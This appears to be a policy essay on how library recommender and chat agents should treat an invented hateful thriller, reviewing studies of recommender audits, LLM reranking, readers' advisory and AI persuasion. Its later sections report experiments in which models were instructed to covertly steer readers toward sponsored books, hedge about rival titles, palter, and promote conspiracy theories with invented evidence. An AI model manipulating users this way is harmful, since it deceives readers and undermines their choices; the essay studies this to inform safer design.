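The reply is right about promotion but overlooks why each book is absent. An ordinary book misses the home screen by chance or because other books suit the patron better, and it may appear tomorrow. A rule keeps *The Last Clean Valley* off permanently because of its content. Unlike chance, this unequal treatment needs a justification. The evidence on prejudice is a weak one, and the risk of seeming to endorse the book is a somewhat better one.

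The rule conceals a book if patrons have no other practical way to find it. A patron who has never heard of the title should still be able to find it in the ordinary catalog by browsing thrillers, following a subject heading or looking up the author. If a library replaced its whole catalog with an agent that suggests five books at a time, the concealment objection would succeed, because patrons would have no way to find a book the agent never suggested.

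### What audits of recommenders have found

The case for limiting unrequested suggestions would be stronger if recommenders were known to lead people toward extreme material. Early research suggested they did. O'Callaghan and colleagues reported in 2015 that people who watched an extreme-right video on YouTube were likely to be offered more such videos. In 2023, Haroon and colleagues found that YouTube's recommendations reinforced partisan differences in what people saw.

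Other audits have found little or none of this. *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) calls the evidence mixed. It cites a study of real users by Brown and colleagues (2022), which found no extremist "rabbit holes" on the modern site and only very mild ideological narrowing. Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) used automated accounts to separate the recommender's influence from users' own choices, and found that the recommender steered people with extreme tastes toward more moderate videos. Chen and colleagues (2023) traced much of the traffic to extremist channels to subscriptions and links from other websites.

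Researchers have not settled the disagreement. Three people worked on both the 2026 paper and the 2024 experiment, and three members of Oak's team worked on the 2023 audit that found reinforcement. The findings probably conflict partly because YouTube has changed its system repeatedly, and partly because automated accounts that always accept a suggestion behave differently from people. Oak and colleagues also cite reviews in which 8 to 10% of recommendations posed a detectable risk, but their idea of harm includes clickbait and addictive videos as well as hatred.

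On balance, the evidence better fits a small group of people who seek out extreme material and accept more when a site offers it. It does not support the claim that recommenders routinely turn ordinary viewers into extremists. A reassuring audit of YouTube is limited evidence about a library app, because YouTube has spent years adjusting its recommender in response to criticism, while a library's vendor may just connect a general language model to a catalog.

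### Language models as rerankers

Ghasemian and colleagues tested roughly that arrangement, using videos. They used the viewing records of 128 American adults, which the media company Nielsen collected in 2021 and 2022. Automated accounts had replayed each person's videos in order and recorded the 30 suggestions YouTube placed beside each one. The researchers divided these records into overlapping sessions of ten watched videos and kept those with enough political or social content, which left 9,848 sessions from 97 people.

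They then gave language models a summary of each watched video and each of the 30 suggestions, and asked them to reorder the suggestions to suit the viewer's recent history. The models were GPT-4o-mini, the much newer GPT-5.6 Sol, and the open-weight Qwen3.8. A second prompt added an instruction to include diverse legitimate viewpoints and not to promote conspiratorial, extremist or misleading content. The models still had to rank all 30 videos, so they could move a video down but not remove it.

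The main results cover 5,965 right-leaning sessions from 76 people, because the left-leaning sessions were few and contained little problematic content. "Problematic" here means conspiratorial or extremist. The researchers measured it in two ways. One is the chance that a problematic video ranks above one that is not, where 0.50 means the order ignores the difference. The other is the problematic share of the top five places, with more weight on higher places:

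share = (total weight of the problematic videos) ÷ (total weight of all five), where the weight of place *r* is 0.9^(*r* − 1)

A single problematic video in third place gives a share of 0.20.

| Who ordered the videos | Chance of ranking higher, history only | Chance with the added instruction | Top-five share, history only | Top-five share with the added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 0.48 | n/a | 0.20 | n/a |
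| GPT-4o-mini | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3.8 | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.15 |

When asked only to match the history, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3.8 moved problematic videos up. Compared with YouTube's order, these videos' chance of ranking higher rose by about half a standard deviation (0.48 and 0.51, respectively). GPT-5.6 Sol showed no clear change on either measure. The researchers could not establish why, but Sol's safety training may be the reason, since in a separate test it declined 590 of 600 requests to rank videos by partisan match. An operator could change what its readers see by switching models, without changing the prompt.

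The paper describes the increase as affecting viewers whose histories contain such material, but the figures in the table average all right-leaning sessions, including those with no problematic videos in the history. A separate analysis supports the link with viewing history. Under YouTube's order, people who had watched more problematic videos were already offered more of them, and all three models made that relationship steeper when they ranked by history alone.

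A simpler method, ranking videos by how close their embeddings were to the viewer's history, did worse than any of the models and raised the chance to 0.68. Library agents often retrieve books with embeddings too, and an embedding has no prompt where anyone could add a constraint.

Two further experiments, on invented viewing histories, help explain what the rerankers follow. For abortion and immigration, every method ranked videos on the viewer's topic first, even when they came from the opposite political side. For elections, a less distinct topic, the language models tended to favor the viewer's side instead. When all the candidates shared one topic, every method favored the viewer's side. Thrillers resemble this last case because they have much in common, so a reader's history might lead to recommendations of books with the same attitudes, though nobody has tested this on novels.

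Relative to YouTube's order, the added instruction reduced the chance of a problematic video ranking higher by 0.24 standard deviations for GPT-4o-mini, 0.99 for Sol and 0.71 for Qwen3.8. The models also lost most of their gain in matching the viewer's interests. Their scores for how highly they ranked the suggestion most similar to the video the person watched next fell from 0.58–0.64 to 0.51–0.55. YouTube scored 0.50, so the researchers conclude that the constrained models did no worse than the platform.

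That conclusion depends on the measure. In 106 sessions, the video the person watched next was among the 30 suggestions. For these sessions, YouTube scored 0.70, the unconstrained reranker 0.72 and the constrained one 0.59. The sessions come from only 18 people and are biased toward YouTube, which may have prompted some of the choices, but they suggest that the instruction could lower the reranker's score more than the main comparison implies.

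The labels are the study's weakest part. Two people who classified 300 videos agreed only moderately on which were problematic, with a kappa of 0.44, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4o-mini then labeled the full set. It identified 88% of the videos that the final human labels marked as problematic, but only 62% of the videos it flagged were problematic by those labels. Because its prompt was much like the added instruction, part of the improvement may reflect agreement between models. This is plausible because a comparison of models found moderate agreement between their labels.

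The study also did not measure what people would have clicked or believed, because nobody saw the reordered lists. A conspiratorial video is also not necessarily hateful. Still, the study gives operators good reason to test any reranker that uses a reader's history, and to expect that a short written instruction will change the results considerably.

### The home screen

The woman who opened the app to renew a loan should not see *The Last Clean Valley* among the five covers. She loses nothing if the app leaves it out, while showing it could make the library appear to recommend it. The same rule should cover emails and notifications. The rule matters more for music and film, where a service may start playing its next choice before the user has agreed to it.

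Her borrowing history should not change this. If she had borrowed a similar novel last year, a reranker that uses her history might well have put this one first, but borrowing one book isn't an ongoing request for more like it. She may have been studying the earlier book, or she may have hated it.

Instructing the reranker will not be enough to enforce the rule. In the YouTube experiment, the models were given summaries that preserved each speaker's tone and viewpoint. A library's reranker would probably receive only the publisher's description, which gives no hint of the novel's message, so it would have no basis for moving the novel down. A person who has reviewed the book needs to mark its record, and the software should then exclude marked titles from unrequested suggestions before reranking. The mark should not affect title searches, and it should be separate from any filter that refuses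 whole topics, like the one that blocked searches about Tulsa in Primo.

The filter will flag some books by mistake. One history missing from the home screen matters little, but if the filter wrongly flags many of the library's books on racism and genocide, everyone will see noticeably fewer of them there. Reviewers should therefore check flagged books on those subjects first, and the library should compare how often such books appear on the home screen before and after the rule takes effect.

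## When a reader asks: what readers' advisory practice suggests

Three of the five readers want a suggestion rather than a particular title: the graduate student, the man with a train journey ahead, and the woman who loved *The Last Clean Valley*. Librarians call this service readers' advisory, which means suggesting books based on what a person enjoys or needs. In the 1920s the American Library Association's Reading with a Purpose program introduced a topic and prescribed eight to twelve books on it, sometimes in a set order. *Readers' Advisory in the Engineering Library* describes how advisers later stopped judging what was proper to read and became consultants who present a range of choices and let the reader decide.

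### The interview

The Ontario Library Association's *Readers' Advisory Conversation* (2020) divides the work into four steps: approaching the reader, interviewing, suggesting and following up. In the interview, staff ask the reader to describe a book she enjoyed and what she enjoyed about it. They avoid yes-or-no questions like "Do you like mysteries?" Staff learn little from a request for "a good book", which could mean John Grisham or Charles Dickens, depending on the reader.

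The adviser then offers several titles. Smith's *Readers' Advisory* reprints a list of rules by Mary K. Chelton, who taught the subject at Queens College in New York. Chelton explains there that suggestions are "at best imperfect matches", so offering more of them raises the chance of a good one. Staff leave the reader alone with the books so that she can reject some without explaining why.

Advisers are also supposed to stay neutral about taste. The Ontario toolkit quotes the librarian Betty Rosenberg's maxim, "Never apologize for your reading tastes." NoveList, which runs a widely used database for finding similar books, says in its *Readers' Advisory Competencies* (2026) that all staff should avoid personal judgment based on format, genre, authorship or literary merit. This rule is largely a reaction to snobbery. Smith, who co-founded NoveList, recalls that early public librarians seemed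 to value fiction only as a way to draw people toward serious learning. Contempt for a minority is a different kind of fault in a novel than being lowbrow, and NoveList's list does not mention it.

Many librarians don't ask the most important question, which is why the reader liked a book. In a study Kenneth Shearer published in 1992, library students posing as ordinary readers asked for a book like *To Kill a Mockingbird* or another title they had enjoyed. The librarian tried to find out why they had enjoyed it in only 25% of cases. An AI agent could easily ask every time, but it would still have to use the answer well.

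### Appeal factors

Readers rarely describe their tastes in words that a catalog can search. In 1989 the librarians Joyce Saricks and Nancy Brown proposed that advisers match books by "appeal", the features that shape what a book is like to read, as Library Journal's *An RA Big Think* recounts. Tarulli and Caplinger's *In the Eye of the Beholder* illustrates the difference between subject and appeal with Margaret Atwood's *The Blind Assassin*. The novel's subject headings cover Canada in the 1940s, family secrets and sisters, while its appeal terms describe it as character-driven, bleak, haunting and lyrically complex.

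By 2009 Saricks had settled on six factors. The table applies them to the invented novel.

| Factor | What it covers | In *The Last Clean Valley* |
|---|---|---|
| Pacing | How fast the story moves | Fast, with short chapters |
| Characterization | Who the characters are and whose view the reader shares | A lone defender, seen from his own side |
| Story line | What drives the plot | A community drives out an enemy |
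| Tone or mood | The feeling the book creates | Menacing, then triumphant |
| Frame or setting | Place, period and background | A farming valley in the mountains |
| Style or language | How the author writes | Plain and direct |

None of the six records whether the author approves of driving the minority out. A novel that treated the same expulsion as a crime could match this one in nearly every row. NoveList's catalogers also decided, for the most part, not to record negative features such as cardboard characters. An agent that matched books only on these terms would therefore neither seek out nor avoid other hateful novels.

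Appeal and message overlap. The triumphant ending works only for a reader who accepts, at least while reading, that the minority deserves to lose its homes. A reader who says she loved the ending may have loved the expulsion itself or the relief after the suspense.

### Hateful works and disgraced authors

Professional guidance covers authors who behave badly more than books that promote contempt. The American Library Association's *Addressing Challenges to Books by Problematic Authors Q&A*, adopted in January 2022, tells librarians to judge a work by its content and to keep their personal views out of how they present its author. Oltmann (2018), in *How Should Libraries Respond to #MeToo?*, reached the same conclusion about authors accused of sexual misconduct, arguing that librarians who exclude books for their authors' conduct will have no clear point at which to stop. This reasoning protects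 a decent thriller by a bigot much more than it protects *The Last Clean Valley*, because that book's contempt is in the text, and the association concedes that an author's views complicate matters when they influence the work.

Many librarians and booksellers distinguish between keeping a title and recommending it. After the novelist Sherman Alexie was accused of sexual harassment, Stacey Shapiro, a librarian in Tenafly, New Jersey, kept his best-known novel on the shelf but took it off her list of recommendations, according to School Library Journal's *When Cosby's 'Little Bill,' Alexie and Asher are on the Shelf*. One reader of the article replied that withholding a recommendation because of an author's conduct lets patrons down too. Patrick Nathan, who manages a bookshop in St. Paul, Minnesota, told a reporter in a story carried by ArcaMax that he may not personally recommend such authors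 but won't pretend their books don't exist. Nathan's policy suits hateful works better than works by disgraced authors, since a reader of Alexie's novel does not encounter the alleged harassment in it.

Robin Bradford and Becky Spratford, who train library staff, want advisers to go further. Their anti-racist readers' advisory starts from the claim that libraries are not neutral, and they turn down libraries that will not sign a statement agreeing with it. In Circulating Ideas' *Robin Bradford and Becky Spratford*, they argue that advisers overlook books by authors of color even when they are exactly what a reader asked for. Their remedy is ordinary appeal matching. Someone who likes Stephen Graham Jones, a Native American horror writer, should get Stephen King or Victor LaValle, not Tommy Orange, who is also Native American but writes a different kind of book. They do not demand that libraries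 drop hateful works, but Spratford objects to filing an anti-trans book under a general LGBTQ heading, where it could hurt someone who finds it.

Critics reply that a library that takes sides on behalf of a group may misrepresent the group. HxLibraries' *The Certainty Trap and "Taking Sides" in Librarianship* cites a 2020 Gallup poll in which 81% of Black Americans wanted the police presence in their neighborhoods to stay the same or grow. Tarulli, in *Bias in Readers' Advisory Services*, describes a committed liberal librarian who had to compile weekly political news for her community but knew of no conservative sources. An AI developer could have the same blind spot, and its model might then treat conservative thrillers as hateful.

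The two camps would probably give the man on the train similar books, but they disagree about whether an adviser should try to change what people read. Lawrence (2019), in *Reading for Democratic Citizenship*, calls the profession's official standard "pure preference satisfaction", meaning that advisers serve the tastes a reader already has without judging or changing them. Taken literally, this standard would require an adviser to help a reader who enjoys contempt find more of it.

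Librarians do not always follow the standard. When Lawrence asked Brooklyn Public Library for fast-paced horror, one of the ten titles the librarian suggested was *Dawn*, a science fiction novel by the Black author Octavia Butler. The librarian may have wanted to diversify the list, or may just have liked the book, but acknowledged in the reply that *Dawn* was technically science fiction. An agent that departs from a request should be as open about it.

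### The student and the man on the train

The graduate student's request is close to a reference question, because he knows what he needs. The agent should ask which countries and periods he studies, then give him separate lists of primary sources and of scholarship on propaganda and popular fiction. The primary sources would be the hateful novels themselves, with a plain statement that they promote contempt. The agent could find them by the reviewer's mark that keeps them off the home screen. Chelton tells advisers to check that the library owns what they suggest, and this rule is more important for a language model than for a librarian because a model can invent titles.

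He may not be a student, but the agent doesn't need to check, because his request already describes the books he wants. If the agent gave the list only to people who typed "for research", people would learn to type it, and honest readers who were merely curious would get less than those who lied.

The man on the train has asked for any thriller. Chelton warns that people who read a genre seldom like all of it, so the agent could ask whether he prefers spy or courtroom thrillers, or offer several kinds. *The Last Clean Valley* fits his request, but so do dozens of other available thrillers, and the agent can give him what he asked for by picking five of those. The Ontario toolkit notes that violence, sex or profanity can limit a book's appeal. Contempt for an ethnic group can too, and an adviser who knew the novel would be unlikely to recommend it to a stranger as light reading. The agent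 should leave out marked titles when nothing in a request suggests that the reader wants them.

When a reader asks for thrillers with conservative heroes, or about border conflicts, the agent should recommend exactly those thrillers and not treat the request as one for contempt. This works only if reviewers mark a book because it demeans people, not because of its politics.

### What "more like this" can mean

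The admirer's request is the hardest because she may like the novel's message, its pace or its setting. An agent could comply literally, refuse, recommend books that match the novel on appeal factors alone, or ask what she liked.

If the agent complies, it recommends the books most similar to the novel. This isn't paternalistic, since nobody overrules the reader. But the agent would be presenting a guess about her taste as an answer. If she had enjoyed only the chases and the similar books shared the novel's message, she would get bigotry she never asked for.

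A refusal would be honest only if the agent gave the real reason, whereas the error message in Primo hid the filter. Even an honest refusal would leave the reader without a book. Refusing is also the most paternalistic choice, because the agent would be assuming the worst about her for finishing and praising a novel that the library lent her.

Matching on appeal would give her fast, menacing thrillers in remote settings, drawn from unmarked titles. That is useful if she liked the craft. Many admirers of a competent thriller presumably do, though nobody has measured it. But this approach risks dishonesty by omission. If the agent said only "here are five books like it", a reader who had liked the message would not know whether the catalog held nothing similar or the agent was holding something back. The agent can avoid this by saying that it matched the books on pace and setting. She can then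 ask for something else, so little paternalism remains.

An adviser would ask a reader what she liked about any favorite book, and the question leaves the interpretation to her. Answering takes a little of her time and may not help, because many people cannot explain their tastes. The question would become paternalistic if the agent asked it only of people who admired marked books, or worded it so that one answer was plainly wrong.

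The best reply combines the last two approaches. The agent suggests three or four titles, says what they have in common with the novel, and asks what she enjoyed most. She can answer the question, ignore it, or borrow one of the titles. The Ontario toolkit likewise treats a reader's reactions to suggestions as a way to learn what she likes.

Suppose she says the book told the truth about those people and asks for others that do. She has described the same kind of work as the student did, and refusing her would mean treating two readers differently because of motives nobody can check. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Revisiting Libraries and the Contested Terrain of Neutrality* (2024) quotes the librarian James LaRue's view that neutrality means not denying people a shared resource "just because we don’t like the way they think". On that view, the agent should give her the same plainly described list.

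An operator could object that it would knowingly be helping a reader feed her contempt. The objection has some force, because complicity depends partly on the purpose a suggestion serves. It could justify sending her to the catalog's subject search instead of picking the titles most likely to please her, but it would not justify telling her that the library has no such books. The agent's neutrality about taste also doesn't extend to facts, so if she asks whether the minority really are liars and parasites, it should say no.

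### The privacy cost of asking

The admirer answers the question "What did you like about it?" with a statement about an ethnic group, and the system may link that statement to her library account. A librarian would mostly forget it, but a chat log can last for years, and hackers or police may obtain it. The American Library Association calls reading a private matter and says access to information should be confidential.

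According to Smith, 19% of American public libraries offered readers' advisory through a form. Lawrence's form in Brooklyn asked for favorite books, dislikes and exact age. Those forms went to a librarian, whereas a conversational agent may pass the same details to a vendor and on to the company that runs the model.

According to WJLTA, OverDrive says it does not share readers' identifying data or reading activity with the AI model behind Inspire Me. Inspire Me also takes no typed requests, so readers can reveal little to it. Requests to an agent that accepts free text can include personal details, such as a divorce or a neighbor's religion, that remain after readers' names are removed. The United States has no comprehensive privacy law, so readers' privacy depends largely on the library's contract with the vendor. WJLTA warns that permission to use data for "analytics" or "development and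 improvement of services" may cover training AI, and advises libraries to negotiate how long the vendor keeps data and whether readers can delete it.

The simplest way to protect readers' privacy is to ask them for less. An agent can ask about the book without requiring the reader to give a purpose. It can also discard the conversation when the session ends, unless the reader chooses to save it. Above all, the operator should not turn answers into a profile. A stored note that someone enjoys fiction against a minority could ruin that person if it leaked, and it would be false about anyone who had borrowed the book for a class. Offering a varied list, as the Ontario toolkit recommends, lets readers choose without explaining themselves. Their clicks also leave records, which the operator should delete.

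### Limits that readers set for themselves

Some readers want to tell a recommender what to leave out. In *SafeCRS*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained conversational recommenders to respect such limits. In their opening example, someone wants a film for an eight-year-old girl that shows a woman fighting monsters, without guns or gore. *Coraline* meets that limit, while *Resident Evil* has the heroine and the monsters but breaks it.

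Their benchmark, SafeRec, covers 24,408 films and 9,722 games. For films they defined 20 sensitivities, including gore, animal deaths, and hate speech or slurs. They then calculated how risky each film was for each sensitivity. The film site IMDb has a parents' guide that grades films on five dimensions, such as violence and profanity, which the researchers scored from 0 to 3 and weighted by relevance to the sensitivity:

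guide risk = (weighted sum of the five scores) ÷ (3 × sum of the weights)

final risk = the larger of the guide risk and the trigger

The trigger is 1 if users of DoesTheDogDie, a site that catalogs upsetting content, have reported something that matches the sensitivity, and 0 otherwise. A film with a final risk of 0.66 or more violates the limit.

The researchers based the conversations on real film requests from Reddit. A language model assigned each request a sensitivity, and the researchers added a matching sentence to the user's message, such as a plea to avoid gore.

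Training had two stages. In the first, the researchers removed risky films from lists generated by GPT-4o and trained smaller models to write out this filtering, followed by the safe list. In the second, they rewarded the models for naming films that Reddit users had recommended and for listing exactly ten. They penalized safety violations, more heavily near the top of the list. Matches with the Reddit recommendations were rare, so the researchers rescaled each reward separately before adding them, which kept the more frequent safety signal from outweighing relevance.

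GPT-5.2, the most accurate recommender used for comparison, broke the user's limit in 35.1% of its top five suggestions. A trained version of the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B did so in 1.2%. The Llama model was somewhat less accurate. Its ten suggestions included 11.1% of the films that Reddit users had recommended, compared with 13.8% for GPT-5.2.

The models were trained and graded on the same risk scores, which favors them. However, when people checked 150 cases from two other trained versions, they found violations in under 0.5% of suggestions. The benchmark itself is less reliable. In a sample of 50 cases, human checkers judged that the recommendations it counted as correct respected the limit only 74% of the time. It also provides very little evidence about hateful works, because sensitivity to hate speech or slurs accounts for only 0.48% of the film conversations, or about six of the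 1,212 in the test set if they are evenly spread.

The study did not test books, and its method would need changes for a library. The method treats any title with incomplete data as unsafe, which would rule out many obscure books. A warning about slurs also does not distinguish films that condemn racism from films that promote it.

That last fault matters less when the reader has set the limit, so a filter too crude for a whole catalog can still be good enough for one person. Someone who is tired of slurs may want to avoid them even in an anti-racist film. She knows the limit exists, she alone loses the titles it wrongly excludes, and she can lift it at any time. If the operator applied the same filter to everyone, people who had never agreed to it would lose histories of racism without knowing why.

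A limit the system infers does not have this justification. In one of the paper's examples, a Reddit user who had just watched *Manchester by the Sea* wanted another powerful film and said it didn't have to be dark or sad. The language model inferred that the user was sensitive about portrayals of mental health, and the researchers' software added a request to avoid films that stigmatize mental illness, although the user had mentioned neither. This is a convenient way to produce test cases for a benchmark, but in a library it would impose a limit as if the reader had asked for it, and might also store a guess about the reader's health.

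An agent that thinks a reader wants a limit should suggest it and let the reader decide. The man on the train might well accept a limit on books that demean ethnic groups. If he does, the agent should apply it to his later requests until he removes it. If he then asks for *The Last Clean Valley* by title, the agent should still tell him that the library has the book and that it falls under his limit.

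## How a conversational agent's words change what people choose

A conversational agent that suggests a book usually writes something about it too, and the operator has to decide what kind of writing to allow. Salvi and colleagues ran the most useful test of how much this writing matters. In their experiments, people used an agent to choose books, and the researchers compared the effect of putting a title first with the effect of writing favorably about it.

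### Placement and persuasion in a book catalog

In January and February 2026, 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books each chose one title to receive from a catalog of popular recent books. The researchers secretly picked a random fifth of the titles people saw and treated them as sponsored. Because the selection was random, these titles were on average as appealing as the rest, and people choosing at random would have chosen a sponsored one about 20% of the time.

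One group used an ordinary search page with the sponsored titles at the top. The other four groups talked to an agent that ran on one of five leading models and showed five books at a time, with the sponsored one first. The simplest version of the agent showed the catalog's description of each book. In the other three versions, the researchers told the model to persuade people to choose the sponsored book and let it write the descriptions. One of these three showed people a warning and "Sponsored" labels. In another, the researchers also told the model to avoid arousing suspicion.

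| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Detection accuracy | Kept the book over $1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored titles first | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% | 33.1% |
| Chat, sponsored title first | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% | 30.3% |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% | 37.6% |
| Chat with persuasion, warning and labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% | 38.7% |
| Chat with concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% | 38.2% |

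When the chat put a title first, people chose sponsored books only 4.4 points more often than with search, a difference that could easily be chance. Persuasion raised the rate by another 34.4 points. Concealed persuasion was weaker, but it still led people to choose sponsored books about twice as often as they would by chance. The 5.7-point drop with the warning and labels could also be chance, and it compares people from two studies that ran a few weeks apart.

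Most of the large gap must come from the persuasive agents treating the books unequally. These agents wrote their own descriptions while the simplest agent used the catalog's, so the gap might come from model-written text in general, but this is unlikely because the sponsored books were chosen at random. If a model had written equally warmly about all five books, its writing would have given the sponsored one little advantage beyond its position.

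The placement experiment compared listing the sponsored book first with listing it in one of the next four places. It did not test the effect of leaving the book out, since the book was always one of five that people could see with a few swipes. Retrieval and reranking still determine which books a reader can choose from, and the agent's wording then strongly affects which one the reader chooses.

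Everyone in the experiment also had to pick something, but a library patron can close the app without borrowing anything. So the study can't show whether an agent that enthusiastically praises all five books would lead people to borrow more of them.

### What people noticed

Most people did not notice the persuasion. Only 22.3% of people using the openly persuasive agent without labels reported any bias, and 14.6% did when the agent concealed its purpose. People who did notice were usually right about which books the agent favored. About 80% of the books they named in the first group were sponsored, compared with 68% in the second. The detection accuracy in the table is lower because it includes everyone who noticed nothing, scored as zero.

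About 60% of people reported no bias, even with a warning and labels on the screen. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people saw the labels but did not connect them with the agent's arguments. Some may also have thought that an openly labeled promotion did not count as bias.

After choosing, people could keep their book or take a dollar instead. The share who kept the book did not differ significantly between the groups, which Salvi and colleagues read as a sign that persuasion had produced real conviction. But in every group about two-thirds preferred the dollar, although the books in the catalog cost $7.40 on average. Most people didn't care much about the book they had chosen, which makes a choice easier to influence.

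The researchers then explained the experiment, identified the sponsored books and let people choose again between the book and cash. The share of people keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points in each persuasive version and by 3.2 points in the chat that only placed sponsored books first. It barely changed among people who had used search. Most people who had kept their book still wanted it, so learning about the persuasion undid only a small part of its effect.

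### Praise, caveats and flat descriptions

The researchers sorted the models' wording into eleven strategies, six that promote a book and five that make it less attractive. For each conversation they calculated a gap:

gap = (share of sponsored books' descriptions that used the strategy) − (share of other books' descriptions that used it)

The models gave almost every sponsored book praise that went beyond its catalog description (a gap of 96 points). They also linked sponsored books to the reader's stated tastes (65 points), made claims about their reception that nobody could check against the catalog (43 points), and used their popularity as a selling point (33 points). Demonstrably false claims were rare (3 points). Sponsored books' descriptions were 67 words longer on average.

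The models gave the other books caveats or warnings 55 points more often than they did sponsored books, and flat, minimal descriptions 42 points more often. These two strategies predicted people's choices better than any form of praise. With other strategies held equal, people were about 21 points more likely to choose a sponsored book when the model hedged about every rival book and never about the sponsored one than when it hedged about both equally. The corresponding figure was 19 points for flat descriptions and 12 for appeals to personal taste.

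These figures are associations, because the models chose their own strategies and might have used more of them on readers who seemed easy to persuade. The models also praised sponsored books so often that the researchers had few conversations without praise for comparison. Still, the pattern suggests that an operator who bans superlatives and checks nothing else could miss much of the persuasion, since an agent can also favor one book by making the other four sound dull.

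When the model was told to be subtle and to keep its descriptions similar in length, it nearly stopped writing flat descriptions of rival books, and the gap between them and the books it was promoting fell from 42 points to 8. But the model still favored the promoted books, hedging about rivals 38 points more often. Equal length is therefore poor evidence that an agent is treating books equally.

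### What this means for a hateful book

The experiment drew its catalog from lists of readers' favorite books and did not test hateful ones. Many people would probably resist a sales pitch for *The Last Clean Valley* if they knew what it contained. But the publisher's description doesn't reveal the novel's message, so an agent working from that text could promote the book as easily as any other thriller. It is not known whether the agent would succeed as often.

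The models also promoted books because the researchers told them to. A library is unlikely to tell its agent to promote a racist novel, but it could do so by accident. Suppose a library instructs its agent to get readers excited about books that few people have found. That instruction would cover *The Last Clean Valley*. The agent would then promote a title that a rule had selected without regard to its contents, as the models did in the experiment. An instruction to promote any class of books should therefore exclude those that a reviewer has marked as hateful.

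A person can also choose a book without adopting its views. The man on the train might borrow the novel because an agent made it sound thrilling, then give up in disgust after two chapters. In terms of the earlier formula for added harm, Salvi and colleagues measured something close to the number of extra people who start the book, but not how the book changed anyone.

### From choosing a book to changing a belief

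An agent can argue that a book is worth reading, for example by calling *The Last Clean Valley* gripping, or that the book is right, for example by telling readers that the minority really are parasites. Experiments on book choice cannot show how persuasive the second kind of argument would be. The nearest evidence comes from research on political opinions and conspiracy theories.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders. British participants rated a policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text, and rated it again. AI moved their ratings by about 14 points on average, relative to a chat on a neutral subject. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved ratings by 8.3 points, even though they had helped choose the issues and had been paid to research them. The debaters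 were still less persuasive than the AI after hours of practice against it.

The AI's advantage probably came from how much information it supplied. It wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited its replies to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation closely predicted persuasion, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Participants could barely tell which partners had made things up. A two-sentence description of a novel contains few claims about the world, so it probably changes few beliefs. A long conversation in which an agent defends the novel's ideas is closer to what this experiment tested.

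AI could also change what people did. In a further test, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised donations by 21 pence per person over the control group, compared with about 7 pence for professional canvassers.

When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who responded. But a reader might have borrowed a book in the meantime, and reading it could keep influencing their opinions after the conversation with the agent had ended.

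Those participants had agreed to a discussion with someone who would try to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested covert persuasion by a chatbot during everyday use. They built a general-purpose assistant, recruited 3,160 American voters to use it, and gave them four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation.

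Eight weeks of this moved support for a monthly payment by an estimated 1 percentage point in the intended direction, which could be chance. It did have a small effect on a broader measure of opinion, 0.034 standard deviations. Another group used an ordinary assistant for the same period and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved support by 21 points and the broader measure by 0.36 standard deviations.

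The covert assistant rarely had a chance to argue. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create openings, 40% of the group never saw it mention basic income. The mentions were brief, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open one. People who saw more mentions were no more persuaded. Timing may explain some of the difference, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while some of the covert arguments were weeks old when their effect was measured.

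This is no reassurance about book recommendations. The covert assistant could act only when someone raised a suitable subject, but users ask a library agent about books all the time. In the book experiment, concealed persuasion raised the choice of sponsored titles by about 14 points over placement alone. People also already have opinions about government payments, while most have none about five thrillers they've never heard of. The findings are compatible if a few covert words can easily change which book someone borrows but seldom change their opinions.

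Models differ in how well they persuade. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least. In the book experiment, the share of people who chose a sponsored title under open persuasion ranged from 48% with GPT-5.2 to 68% with Claude Opus 4.5. Those differences were not significant once the researchers allowed for the number of comparisons, but each model had only about 80 people. An operator that switches models should still retest the agent's wording.

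### Raising and lowering belief in conspiracy theories

Studies of conspiracy theories are more relevant to hateful books than studies of basic income are, because conspiracy theories are usually false and often accuse a group of secret wrongdoing. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A model then argued for or against it, and the researchers compared participants' belief before and after on a scale from 0 to 100.

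A version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed raised people's belief in a conspiracy theory by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The standard version of GPT-4o produced similar changes of 11.9 and 12.9 points. On average, arguing against the theory was not clearly more persuasive than arguing for it, although very large changes in belief were more common when the model argued against it. In these two experiments, people rated the model as more collaborative and its arguments as stronger when it argued for the theory.

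In a third experiment, the researchers told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Its effect when promoting conspiracies fell to 4.6 points, while its effect when arguing against them stayed at about 11 points. Part of the drop came from the model failing to promote the assigned theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to. In those conversations, it often ended up arguing against the theory as it presented the facts.

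Some persuasion toward false beliefs remained even when the individual claims were mostly true. A model can pick suggestive facts and leave out the context that explains them. The researchers call this paltering, which means using true statements to mislead. An operator that checks each sentence for accuracy may not catch it.

The researchers told four newer models to promote a theory and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theory by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against it instead, and belief fell by 14 points. A developer can evidently build a model that will not promote such claims, but an operator should not assume that its own model will refuse.

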